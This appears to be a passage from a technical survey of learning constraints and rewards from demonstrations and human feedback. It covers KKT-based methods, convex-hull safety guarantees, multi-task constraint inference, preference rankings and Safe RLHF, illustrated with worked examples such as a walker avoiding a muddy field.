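In their work on cost-function uncertainty, Chou and colleagues search for $w$, $\theta$ and $\lambda$ that satisfy the conditions for every demonstration. Their basic problem has no objective to rank solutions, so the answer depends on which one the solver reaches first. For imperfect demonstrations they minimise the total violation of the conditions, but this does not rank the reward and constraint pairs that satisfy the conditions exactly.

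They avoid relying on one arbitrary solution by testing whether a state is safe under every cost and constraint that fit the demonstrations. They require the state to be forbidden and check whether any cost and constraint still fit. If none do, the state is certainly safe. For the driver, this test certifies 90 km/h as allowed and leaves 110 km/h undecided. The certificates are correct if the demonstrations are locally optimal and the assumed families contain the true cost and constraint.

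How much this method can certify depends on which cost functions the analyst allows. In one example, the demonstrator steers around a box. The first family of cost functions has only two weights, but they can be negative, so the demonstrator might have wanted a long path, and Chou and colleagues could certify nothing as safe or unsafe. The second family has 20 weights, all positive, so every cost function in it penalises length, and they recovered the box exactly. The number of unknown weights mattered less than whether any of them could make the detour attractive for its own sake.

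Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, go further and collect every constraint that fits the demonstrations. They then place a belief over this set by assuming that a demonstration is equally likely under any constraint that makes it locally optimal. The update therefore removes the constraints that do not fit and rescales the prior over the rest.

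This keeps the ridge but ignores the evidence from repetition. If we apply the same update to the six pairs of the muddy example, it rules out only "open field, no dislike", because a detour is optimal or tied for optimal under the other five. The probability of a closed field is then 0.6 whether we see the detour on one morning or a thousand.

### Fitting the cost away from the constraint

The third KKT condition suggests a way to separate the two unknowns. Wherever the constraint is inactive, its multiplier is zero and only the cost shapes the trajectory. Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024), in *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, use this in four steps:

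1. Cut each demonstration into overlapping pieces of three points.
2. Estimate the cost weights separately for each piece, as if there were no unknown constraint.
3. Set aside the pieces with unusual weights, on the assumption that a constraint was active there, and fit one cost to the rest.
4. Hold that cost fixed and find the obstacles that best account for all the demonstrations.

The cost explains the typical behavior in the demonstrations, and the constraint explains the exceptions. This can identify both if the demonstrator spends enough time away from the obstacles and has the same preferences everywhere.

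Chaubey and colleagues also measured what happens if the analyst guesses the cost instead. In eight simulated scenarios, they raised one cost weight and lowered another by the same amount. The weights on the state add up to 1. Overlap is the area shared by the inferred and true obstacles divided by the total area they cover.

| Error in the two weights | Scenarios solved within ten minutes | Average overlap |
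|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.994 |
| 0.001 | 75% | 0.869 |
| 0.005 | 37.5% | 0.494 |
| 0.02 | 12.5% | 0.242 |
| Cost learned by the method | 100% | 0.994 |

The failures seem to have been total. Two nearly perfect recoveries and six complete failures would give the average overlap of 0.242, and the high accuracy scores reported alongside it fit that pattern. The sensitivity to an error of 0.001 is striking, but the simulated demonstrations were exactly optimal, and such an error might matter less in a method designed for noisy human demonstrations.

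Real demonstrations were harder to divide. When a person guided a robot arm to drop a ball from a cup into a bucket, the third step set aside many pieces in which the person had merely moved inefficiently. The method still found the constraint, partly because several demonstrations left enough ordinary pieces to fit the cost.

The larger risk comes from a dislike that applies in only one place, such as a walker's distaste for a muddy field. The method's cost function is a fixed quadratic in position, speed and effort, so it has no term for mud. If the walker steers around the field, the pieces of the path along its edge will look unusual, and the method will infer an obstacle.

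### Constraints without unsafe data

Zhang and colleagues' method also uses the KKT conditions, but the learner is given the reward and has to infer only the constraint and how the system moves.

The method's main addition is evidence about places the expert never went. It learns a model of how the system moves from the demonstrations. It then takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations and uses the model to try 64 random variations of the expert's actions on each. It scores every variation by its reward plus the estimated value of the state where it ends. If a variation scores higher than the expert's actions, the method trains the constraint network to mark it as forbidden. Nobody has to carry out the variations, so the method needs no unsafe data.

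This regulariser assumes that an expert would have taken any better option that was allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher-scoring variation must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is globally optimal and the movement model and value estimate are exact, though they do not expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice. The proof also requires the correct reward. If the assumed reward counts only distance, the shortcut across the muddy field scores −1 and the detour −3, so the method would mark the field as forbidden even for a walker who is allowed to cross it but hates mud.

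A second term in the training objective penalises constraint values far from zero at the demonstrated points. Since zero marks the boundary, the term favours a boundary close to where the expert went. For the driver at 100 km/h, it favours a speed limit near 100 km/h over one at 130 km/h.

The method works well when given the true reward. In four simulated mazes, the constraints it inferred had an average overlap of 0.707 with the forbidden regions, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also received data containing possible violations. A simpler version, for constraints of known form, estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98 from a single trajectory of a simulated runner. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, its estimate was −2.05, and Zhang and colleagues link the error to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT conditions less well.

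### When one pair is enough

A single pair can usually reproduce behaviour in the setting where the demonstrations took place, because every pair on the ridge predicts that behaviour. Each explanation in the table fits the porter's 88% equally well. The last two columns show the share of ward trips each one predicts when the setting changes, first if the hospital lifts any rule, and then if the courtyard route is instead shortened to 12 minutes.

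| Explanation | Now | Rule lifted | Faster courtyard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike worth 3 per ward trip, no rule | 88% | 88% | 27% |
| No dislike, a fine worth 3 per ward trip | 88% | 99% | 27% |
| No dislike, a cap on ward trips at 88% | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Minutes worth 0.4 each, no rule | 88% | 88% | 69% |

The fine and the cap both have a multiplier of 3 in the original setting, but they differ when the courtyard becomes faster. Going through the ward then saves only two minutes, and a porter who doesn't dislike it would go that way on 88% of trips anyway, so the cap no longer changes anything. Its multiplier falls to zero, while the fine's stays at 3. A method that stores a constraint as a fixed penalty will be wrong about a cap when the surroundings change, even if it correctly inferred that there was a rule.

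Analysts can test how much to trust a single reward and constraint pair by fitting again with a different selection rule. For a two-level method, they can change the starting point and the ratio of the step sizes. For a split like Jang and colleagues', they can add or remove a task feature, and for a KKT method they can solve for the largest and smallest limits that still fit. If all these fits lead to the same action in the intended use, one pair is enough. If they lead to different actions, analysts need a different kind of evidence, such as demonstrators with different goals, as in Shah and colleagues' work.

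## Adding demonstrations with different goals, stakes and surroundings

After five ordinary detours, the probability that the muddy field is closed is about 0.76, and further ordinary mornings raise it slowly. A detour taken on a morning when its penalty is much higher is better evidence. Suppose that on the sixth morning a bridge on the detour is down, which raises the detour's penalty from 3 to 13. Even for a walker with $w=6$, the penalty for crossing the field would be only 7. If the field were open, this walker would take the detour on only about one such morning in 400.

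If the walker goes round anyway, the probability of a closed field rises from 0.76 to 0.999. This one detour is as much evidence against the explanation that the walker has $w=6$ as about 330 ordinary detours. If the walker crosses instead, that rules out a hard constraint. The table shows how the effect of a sixth detour depends on its cost.

| Cost of the sixth detour | Chance of it if the field is open and $w=6$ | Ordinary detours it is worth against $w=6$ | Probability of a closed field afterwards |
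|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 38 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 117 | 0.96 |
| 13 | 0.0025 | 331 | 0.999 |

The expensive detour shows that the field is closed, but not how much the person dislikes mud. It lowers the probability of $w=6$ from 0.49 to its prior value of 1/3, because a detour past a closed field is no evidence about mud. A crossing would raise that probability to 0.97, because it would show that the field was open, and someone who avoided an open field on five earlier mornings almost certainly dislikes mud.

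The detour's extra cost has to exceed the walker's largest plausible dislike of crossing the field. If the analyst also allows for $w=10$, with equal priors on all four values, the high-cost detour raises the probability of a closed field from 0.67 to 0.97. But a walker with $w=15$ would still go round an open field on 95% of such mornings.

Whatever raises the stakes must also leave the dislike and the rule unchanged. If heavy rain had washed the bridge away, the field would be muddier too. If that doubled every dislike, a walker who normally has $w=6$ would be indifferent between the two routes, and a detour would raise the probability of a closed field only to 0.87. In an emergency, people may also break rules they would normally keep. If half of all walkers would cross a closed field when the bridge is down, a detour still raises the probability to 0.998, but a crossing lowers it only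 to 0.61.

Higher stakes can also reveal a cap. In the earlier example, the demonstrator takes the better of two actions 75% of the time, and the analyst cannot tell whether a cap is holding that share down, however many choices they observe. If the analyst makes the better action worth 3 more, a demonstrator with no cap will take it about 98% of the time, while one already at the cap will stay at 75%. This test would not reveal a fixed fine on the better action, because the share would rise just as it would if the demonstrator disliked that action by the same amount.

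### Five walkers instead of one

Watching more people also gives better evidence. Suppose five different walkers each take the ordinary detour once, and their dislikes of mud are independent draws from 0, 2 and 6. If the field were open, each would have a 53% chance of going round, so all five would do so only 4% of the time. The probability of a closed field is then 0.96, compared with 0.76 after five detours by one walker. The evidence is stronger because one person's strong dislike of mud could explain all five detours by that person, but not detours by five independent walkers.

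This result depends mostly on the assumption that the five demonstrators' dislikes are independent. If all five share the same unknown dislike, perhaps because they all wear the same unsuitable shoes, the probability falls back to 0.76. An analyst who considers shared and independent dislikes equally likely gets 0.85. Varying the demonstrators separates what they have in common from what differs between them, but what they have in common can be a dislike just as easily as a rule.

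### Why one shared penalty may not exist

Several demonstrators may have different unknown rewards but obey the same rules. Lindner and colleagues show, using an example with one state and two actions, that it can be impossible to model such demonstrators by giving each a separate reward and adding one penalty that applies to everybody.

Suppose a hospital has two lifts, and a rule lets each carry at most half of the trolleys, so the only permitted policy is to use each lift half the time. One porter gets the same reward from either lift, and another gets 1 more from the second lift. A shared penalty must be equal for both lifts to explain the first porter's even split, but 1 higher for the second lift to explain the other porter's. No single penalty can explain both splits, even if the analyst knows both rewards.

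In the same hospital example, inferring only a reward can be unsafe. An even split is optimal for a perfectly rational porter only if both lifts have equal reward. But then always taking the first lift is also optimal, and that breaks the rule. Noise in the porters' choices removes this problem, because a noisy porter with equal rewards splits the trips evenly without being told to. The penalty, however, still has to cancel a different preference for each porter.

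### Staying within what people have demonstrated

Lindner and colleagues therefore avoid inferring the rewards at all. They describe each demonstrator's policy $\pi_i$ by its feature expectations $\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)$, the expected discounted total of each feature. They assume that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights and limits. If two policies both keep within a limit on such a sum, any mixture of them does too. So if all $k$ demonstrated policies are safe, a new policy $\pi$ is safe too whenever its feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs:

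$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = q_1 \mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + \dots + q_k \mathbf{f}(\pi_k).$$

The weights $q_1, \dots, q_k$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The policies that can be formed with such weights make up the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest set that contains them and has no dents or holes. To plan for a new task, the method converts the hull's faces into linear constraints and finds the highest-reward policy that satisfies them.

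For example, drivers can be described by the share of time they spend speeding and the share they spend too close to the car in front. If four drivers have shares of (0, 0), (0.2, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), their hull is a square. A new driver who speeds 15% of the time and follows too closely 10% of the time is inside the square and therefore certainly safe.

No larger set has the same guarantee. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and constraints makes every demonstration optimal but forbids that policy. This is because the permitted policies might be exactly those in the hull.

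Some policies outside the hull may be permitted, but others must be forbidden if each demonstration is optimal for its driver's unknown reward and no driver is indifferent among all four. The driver at (0.2, 0.2) could have copied any of the others, so this driver must put a positive value on extra speeding, extra closeness or both, and a negative value on neither. This driver would prefer (0.3, 0.3), so that policy must be forbidden. The policy at (0.3, 0.1) has more speeding but less closeness, and the demonstrations do not settle whether it is permitted. An analyst can therefore divide policies into safe, unsafe and undecided without knowing anyone's reward.

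The safety guarantee holds even if the demonstrations are suboptimal, but finding the best safe policy requires varied demonstrations. If drivers at the four corners are equally common, eleven drivers give at least a 95% chance that the corner best for the next task is among them. This assumes that the next task comes from the same distribution as the drivers' rewards, and that rewards are weighted sums of the features. Lindner and colleagues' general bound, which allows for rare corners, requires about 350 drivers. Their bound for noisy drivers requires about two billion with two features, $\beta=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, so it is little help in deciding how many people to record.

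Another practical problem is that the analyst observes only trips, not the policies that produced them. Suppose there are 200 drivers, four limits, and costs that can total 10 on a trip. Estimating every cost to within 0.5, with 95% probability overall, takes about 1,900 trips per driver by the standard inequality for averages. Lindner and colleagues' published bound gives about 770 with four features, but their derivation leaves out a square.

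They tested the method on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals, 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times, and four constraints. Over 100 random grids, it consistently returned safe policies that approached the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulated. The methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did not learn safe policies, including one that was given every demonstrator's true reward and had to learn only a shared penalty. Copying the best single demonstration worked as well as the hull when the agent moved the same way in training and testing, but it became unsafe when the researchers trained with a 20% chance of a random action and tested with none.

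A simulated road junction was a harder test. The rules allowed the car to speed in at most 20% of steps, follow too closely in 20%, leave the road in 10% and collide in 5%. The method stayed safe and earned high returns with about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, so the car waited before the junction, which was safe but earned nothing. The reward-only methods usually avoided crashes, which also reduced reward, but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the task.

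In one version of the test, every demonstrator turned left or right, and the learner had to drive straight on. It did so safely, but only because Lindner and colleagues restricted the features to speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road. If the features had included direction of travel, driving straight would have been outside the hull, since nobody had done it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that using all the features would take more, and more varied, demonstrations. The choice of features is therefore a strong assumption about what the rules could be.

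In the muddy field example, the hull provides a safe plan but doesn't explain why the demonstrators avoided the field. If one feature is time spent on the field, that feature is zero in every demonstration, so the learner must stay off whether the field is closed or merely unpleasant. The hull also contains no probabilities, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate how likely it is that the detour is unnecessary. A demonstrator with a special exemption undermines the guarantee, because if one of the recorded vehicles is an ambulance that may exceed the speed limit, the hull treats its speed as safe for every vehicle.

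### Many tasks with known rewards

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, also use demonstrations of several tasks that share constraints, but they give the learner the reward for each task. Their method alternates between two steps. It trains a policy for every task under the current constraint, then looks for the cost function $c$ that best separates these policies from the experts':

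$$\max_{c}\; \sum_{i} \bigl[J(\pi^i, c) - J(\pi^i_E, c)\bigr].$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost of a policy, $\pi^i$ is the learner's policy for task $i$ and $\pi_E^i$ is the expert's. A place gets a high cost if the learner goes there for reward and the experts do not.

With demonstrations of only one task, the learner can easily infer too many constraints. If its policy is noisy, it occasionally visits every reachable place, and it can best separate that policy from the expert's by forbidding everywhere the expert never went. Demonstrations of other tasks correct this by showing experts passing through some of those places.

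Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using ten tasks with different goals. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for every step inside one, so the learner had to infer where the walls were. From one task, the learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and averaging them, or taking the largest penalty at each place, also failed. A single constraint fitted to all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

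Recovering a constraint exactly is much more demanding. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 400 on a grid of 100 cells with four actions. The constraint must hold back every expert, and no expert's policy can be equivalent to a mixture of the others. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal for most purposes and prove a weaker result. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, a constraint learned from enough tasks gives policies that are, on average, nearly as safe and successful as the experts', even if the constraint is wrong in places those tasks rarely involve.

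The method also avoids the problem with the two lifts because it scales the learned cost separately for each task. If the second lift carries a cost that is multiplied by 0 for the indifferent porter and by 1 for the other, an even split is optimal for both.

Kim and colleagues criticise the hull for restricting the learner to replaying what experts have done, which could be far from optimal on a new task. This is accurate for Lindner and colleagues' grids, where the features recorded every state and action, but less accurate for the junction, where the learner drove a route that no one had demonstrated. The more important difference is that the hull needs a list of features that rules might limit, while Kim and colleagues' method needs the rewards.

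If the known rewards leave out something that all the experts dislike, adding tasks won't help. Suppose the analyst's rewards count only minutes, and ten walkers who all hate mud go on different errands. Each time a walker avoids a muddy field that would have been a shortcut, the analyst gains apparent evidence that the field is closed, so ten errands can make this wrong conclusion look better supported than one would.

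### Unlabelled demonstrators with different tastes

Shah and colleagues estimate the tastes as well. The analyst chooses the number of taste groups but does not say who belongs to which. Each group has its own reward weights, and all groups share one set of forbidden states. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each trajectory came from each group, given the current weights and constraints.
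2. Refit every group's weights, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group.
3. Among the states nobody visited, forbid the one that most improves the fit to all the trajectories, and continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

If the groups are equally large and a trajectory has probability 0.02 for grass-lovers and 0.005 for rock-lovers, it counts as 0.8 of a trajectory for grass-lovers and 0.2 for rock-lovers. Expectation-maximisation alternates between computing these weights and refitting each group's model to the weighted trajectories. It never lowers the likelihood as long as each step improves the fit, but it may stop at a local optimum.

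On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the earlier method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the method Malik, Anwar and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If each cell counts as either forbidden or allowed, these errors correspond to less than one, about six, and nine wrong cells out of 25. The two other methods assume a single known reward, so a mixture of demonstrators who prefer grass and demonstrators who prefer rock was bound to put them at a disadvantage.

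A second experiment suggests that the improvement did not come from the separate taste groups. Shah and colleagues ran their algorithm on 50 random sets of demonstrations from two kinds of expert, once with a single group and once with two. The values after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Measure | One taste group | Two taste groups |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 ± 0.0376 | 0.0233 ± 0.0324 |
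| Precision: share of inferred constraints that are real | 0.857 ± 0.176 | 0.869 ± 0.157 |
| Recall: share of real constraints found | 0.935 ± 0.141 | 0.955 ± 0.109 |
| F1: combined score for precision and recall | 0.891 ± 0.155 | 0.907 ± 0.129 |

With one group, the error was already as low as in the comparison with the earlier methods. Adding a second group raised the F1 score by 0.016, about a tenth of the standard deviation across runs. It also raised the average log-likelihood by 0.033 per trajectory, an improvement that Shah and colleagues report as statistically significant. Over the 20 trajectories of their main experiment, the total gain would be only about 0.7. Akaike's criterion, a common rule for comparing models, would require a gain of more than 5 to justify four extra weights and a group share.

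With either number of groups, the algorithm still wrongly forbade some unvisited cells, and about one in seven of the constraints it inferred was wrong. When Shah and colleagues enlarged the grid but kept 20 demonstrations, the algorithm wrongly forbade a slightly larger share of the allowed cells, because the demonstrations covered less of the grid.

The fitted rewards for both groups have negative weights on water, and the algorithm also marks the water as forbidden, so the same avoidance appears in the results twice. Shah and colleagues count the negative weights as correct. But the simulation made it impossible to enter water, so the trajectories contain no information about how much either expert disliked it. Once the model forbids all the water, its likelihood no longer depends on that weight. The negative values may be left over from early rounds, when the model had no constraint yet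 and could explain the avoidance only as a dislike.

So the order of the steps can also affect what the algorithm finds. In the muddy example, forbidding the field raises the log-likelihood by 2.13 per detour if the current estimate of the dislike is 0, but by only 0.018 if earlier steps have already raised the estimate to 6. With the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in the 50-run experiment, the algorithm would forbid the field in the first case but not in the second. And if the learner is later allowed to enter the water, it will still keep out because of the weight. To check for double counting, an analyst can set the suspect weight to zero after fitting. If the likelihood does not change, the data do not support the weight.

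### The same demonstrator in other surroundings

An analyst can also compare one person's behaviour at different fields. Suppose the walker comes to a second muddy field that is known to be open, where the shortcut saves the same amount. If the walker crosses it once, the probability that the first field is closed rises from 0.76 to 0.98, because a strong dislike of mud becomes unlikely. If the walker goes round the second field too, the probability falls to 0.64. Behaviour at the second field is evidence about the first because the walker's taste and the first field's rule are correlated in the joint posterior. The calculation assumes that the walker dislikes both fields equally.

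For rewards alone, researchers have worked out when different surroundings are enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the set of rewards that fit one noisy demonstrator's policy:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

The number $\lambda$ measures the noise. Any function $v$ of the state fits equally well, so the reward is identified only up to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

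Observing demonstrators with different discount factors can help an analyst detect a change in the reward. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and in either room the demonstrator can stay or move to the other. We then add 1 to the reward for staying in A, add 10 for leaving A and subtract 9 for entering it. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 gets an extra 10 for leaving now, and $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ for waiting one step and then leaving, so the change has no effect on behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.5, waiting adds only $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$, so that demonstrator would leave sooner than before. An analyst who observes both demonstrators can therefore detect the change.

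Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that an analyst can run before collecting data. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the transition matrices for action $a$ in two environments with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}|-1.$$

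Each of the two environments has its own unknown $v$, so there are $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns. One combination of them can never be determined, because adding a constant to the reward does not change behavior. For the two rooms and the two discount factors, the matrix is four by four and has the required rank of 3, one less than the number of unknowns.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards remain unidentified however many experts the analyst observes. The analyst cannot learn how much demonstrators value a part of the state that their actions don't affect. For example, the analyst cannot learn how much they enjoy a sunny day, because they can't change the weather. This matters only if the learner will later be able to influence that part of the state.

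### When the constraints are unknown too

Both results assume that every action has a positive probability and that the same reward governs behaviour in both environments. Unknown constraints can break either assumption.

A hard constraint gives an action a probability of zero, whose logarithm is not finite, but the equation still holds for the allowed actions if $v$ is the value of acting within the constraint. An analyst can therefore delete the rows for forbidden actions and run the test on the rest. In the two rooms, forbidding the move from A to B leaves three rows with rank 3, so the rewards of the three allowed actions are still identified up to a constant. Forbidding movement in both directions leaves two rows, and the test fails. The demonstrations don't reveal the reward of a forbidden action in either case, so a walker's dislike of mud stays unknown if every muddy field is closed.

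Under an active soft constraint, noisy demonstrators again act as if their reward were $r - \Psi\xi$, with costs $\Psi$ and multipliers $\xi$. The multipliers depend on the surroundings, so the two environments have effective rewards $r - \Psi\xi_1$ and $r - \Psi\xi_2$. Comparing them can reveal at most the difference between $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, so a limit that has the same multiplier in both environments can't be distinguished from a dislike. If the analyst knows that the limit is inactive in one environment, the comparison does separate the limit from a dislike, because behaviour in that environment depends only on the reward.

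This ambiguity can cause errors when the learned reward is used under new conditions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for noisy demonstrators with known costs, a learned reward must be correct up to a constant to reliably give the right behaviour under all small changes to the dynamics and all possible limits on those costs.

Learned constraints can also depend on how the demonstrator moves. According to *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Qadri and colleagues proved that an ideal multi-task learner recovers every state from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failure states themselves. For a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s², this includes every position within 25 metres of the wall. For a lorry at the same speed that slows by only 4 m/s², the distance is 50 metres,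 so a lorry using the car's constraint would start braking too late.

Recording the same driver in a car and a lorry could help separate a rule from a preference. A driver who keeps 25 metres away in the car and 50 in the lorry is probably avoiding a collision, while one who keeps 60 metres away in both may just prefer more space.

### Places nobody had a reason to visit

High stakes, varied goals and new surroundings all work by giving somebody a reason to enter the place in question. If demonstrator $i$ would enter $C$ with probability $p_i(C)$ when free to do so, and none of them enters it, the total evidence for a prohibition is

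$$-\sum_i \log\bigl(1-p_i(C)\bigr).$$

When every $p_i(C)$ is close to zero, so is the sum. If a hundred people on different errands each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of entering a dead-end lane when it is open, seeing none of them enter raises the odds that the lane is closed by only about 1%.

The methods treat such a place differently, but none can determine whether it is forbidden. Lindner and colleagues' hull leaves its status undecided and keeps the learner out. Shah and colleagues' algorithm may classify it as forbidden if the threshold is low enough. In Kim and colleagues' method, the network's output depends on how it generalises from nearby places. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions* warns that if the learner's policy reaches safe states that the experts never visited, the method will add those states to the constraint.

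Giving the demonstrator an errand in the lane would settle the matter quickly. For the earlier tile, with prior odds of 9 to 1 against a prohibition, it took about 2,200 trips that avoided the tile before a prohibition became more likely than not. If the errand would make a demonstrator who is allowed to enter the tile do so half the time, four such trips are enough.

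## Asking people for comparisons, labels and answers

Demonstrations show only what people chose to do. Asking them is often quicker than arranging a situation in which they would choose differently. An analyst can ask someone to compare two trajectories, label one, stop a machine when it goes wrong, or say whether a rule exists. Each kind of answer gives information about a different combination of reward and constraint.

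### Comparisons measure a total

Most methods that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(R_A - R_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total scores the person gives the trajectories. If the porter counts rule-breaking against a route, the score of a ward trip includes both the porter's own penalty $a$ and the rule's penalty $b$. Ranking a ward trip against a courtyard trip therefore measures only $a+b$, which the recorded trips already measured. More such rankings would narrow the ridge by estimating $a+b$ more precisely, but they would not shorten it, because they don't show how the sum splits between $a$ and $b$.

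The analyst can instead ask which route the porter would prefer if the hospital allowed both. The answer then doesn't depend on $b$, so it measures $a$. For the walker, such a question gives as much information as one morning at a second muddy field known to be open, provided the walker can set the rule aside when answering.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats ordinary preferences as an unknown mixture of several objectives. According to the paper, earlier methods need someone to split up the objectives, either by giving the task reward or by collecting a separate label for each objective.

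### Rankings that include violations

People who obey a hard constraint never demonstrate how bad it would be to break it. A ranking can provide this information without anyone breaking the constraint, because the violating trajectories can be simulated. In an example from Papadimitriou and Brown, one path across a small grid is good, another enters an orange area, and a third enters a slightly worse red area. But even a complete and correct ranking of the three does not show that the good path is far better than the other two.

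Consistent rankings also put almost no upper limit on severity. Suppose people prefer the good path in all 60 comparisons. A gap of 10 in the total score would produce this result 99.7% of the time, and a gap of 100 practically always, so the data barely distinguish the two gaps.

Papadimitriou and Brown therefore ask for groups and margins. The person sorts the trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and then estimates how large one gap between groups is compared with another. The method subtracts a margin $m$ in the comparison model:

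$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\bar R_A - \bar R_B) - m\bigr),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward per state. With $\beta=1$ and a margin of 3, the better trajectory needs a lead of 3 just to reach a probability of one half, so the fitted penalties have to grow. To choose the margins, the method tries several combinations, repeats the inference for each, and keeps the one whose gaps best match the person's estimate. In their test with an orange and a red region, it chose margins of 0 between good and bad, 2.9 between bad and very bad, and 6.0 between good and very bad.

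Sorting 180 demonstrations into three groups of 60 produces 10,800 ranked pairs and takes much less work than comparing the pairs one by one. But the likelihood treats these pairs as independent even though they come from only 180 judgements, so the posterior will be narrower than the evidence justifies. Averaging over states can also distort severity. One step into an area with a penalty of 100 lowers the average by 5 in a 20-step trajectory but by only 0.5 in a 200-step one, although both trajectories break the rule once.

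Another of their experiments shows how useful known violations are. A simulated runner was penalized for going beyond position 8, and a simulated four-legged robot for going beyond position 10. With 100 good and 100 bad trajectories, the method located the boundaries with typical errors of about 0.3 and 0.4. An earlier method for soft constraints, given 200 good trajectories, was off by about 8.4 and 10.2, which put the boundaries close to the start. Only the newer method was given trajectories labeled as bad, so the result reflects the value of that information as much as the quality of the algorithm.

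A severe penalty is not necessarily a prohibition, because an intense dislike could produce the same rankings and margins.

### What rankings omit about a limit

Ranking trips by cost does not determine whether a policy satisfies a soft constraint, such as a limit of 2 on the average cost per trip. Four trips costing 1, 1, 1 and 3 average 1.5 and satisfy the limit, while four costing 1, 1, 1 and 9 average 3 and exceed it. Both sets have the same ranking, and labelling each trip as above or below 2 also gives the same result for both.

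Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, gave the learner the task reward and had it infer the costs from rankings and safety labels. With the standard Bradley–Terry model, the trained policies exceeded the true cost limit in five of six simulated robot tasks. In one navigation task with a limit of 20, the average cost was 27.0.

Their remedy is a "dead zone", which pushes the estimated costs of unsafe trajectories further above the limit. This lowered the average cost in the navigation task to 18.5, while the reward fell only from 24.3 to 23.4. During training, the method adjusts the dead zone's width so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. But in the four-trip example, that share is one in four in both cases, so the dead zone adds an assumption that violations tend to have high costs. This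 assumption is reasonable for a robot whose first collision often leads to others, but it can't be inferred from the labels alone.

### Separate labels for quality and permission

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements about quality and safety for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, when a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

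Two models learn from these judgements. The reward model uses the helpfulness rankings. The cost model $C$ uses the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and its training maximizes the average over all pairs of

$$\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr) + \log\sigma\bigl(s_w C(y_w)\bigr) + \log\sigma\bigl(s_l C(y_l)\bigr).$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, as if the crowdworkers had compared each answer with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The rankings alone can't locate this boundary, because adding 5 to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged.

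Six answers to a prompt give 15 comparisons and six labels. The formula above counts each label once for every pair that includes the answer, so it has 30 label terms and 15 comparison terms. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparisons heavily outweigh the labels, but it counts each label only once.

The language model then learns to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a limit. The multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalized, rises when average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators rated the final model both more helpful and more harmless than the original. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, and none gave as good a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

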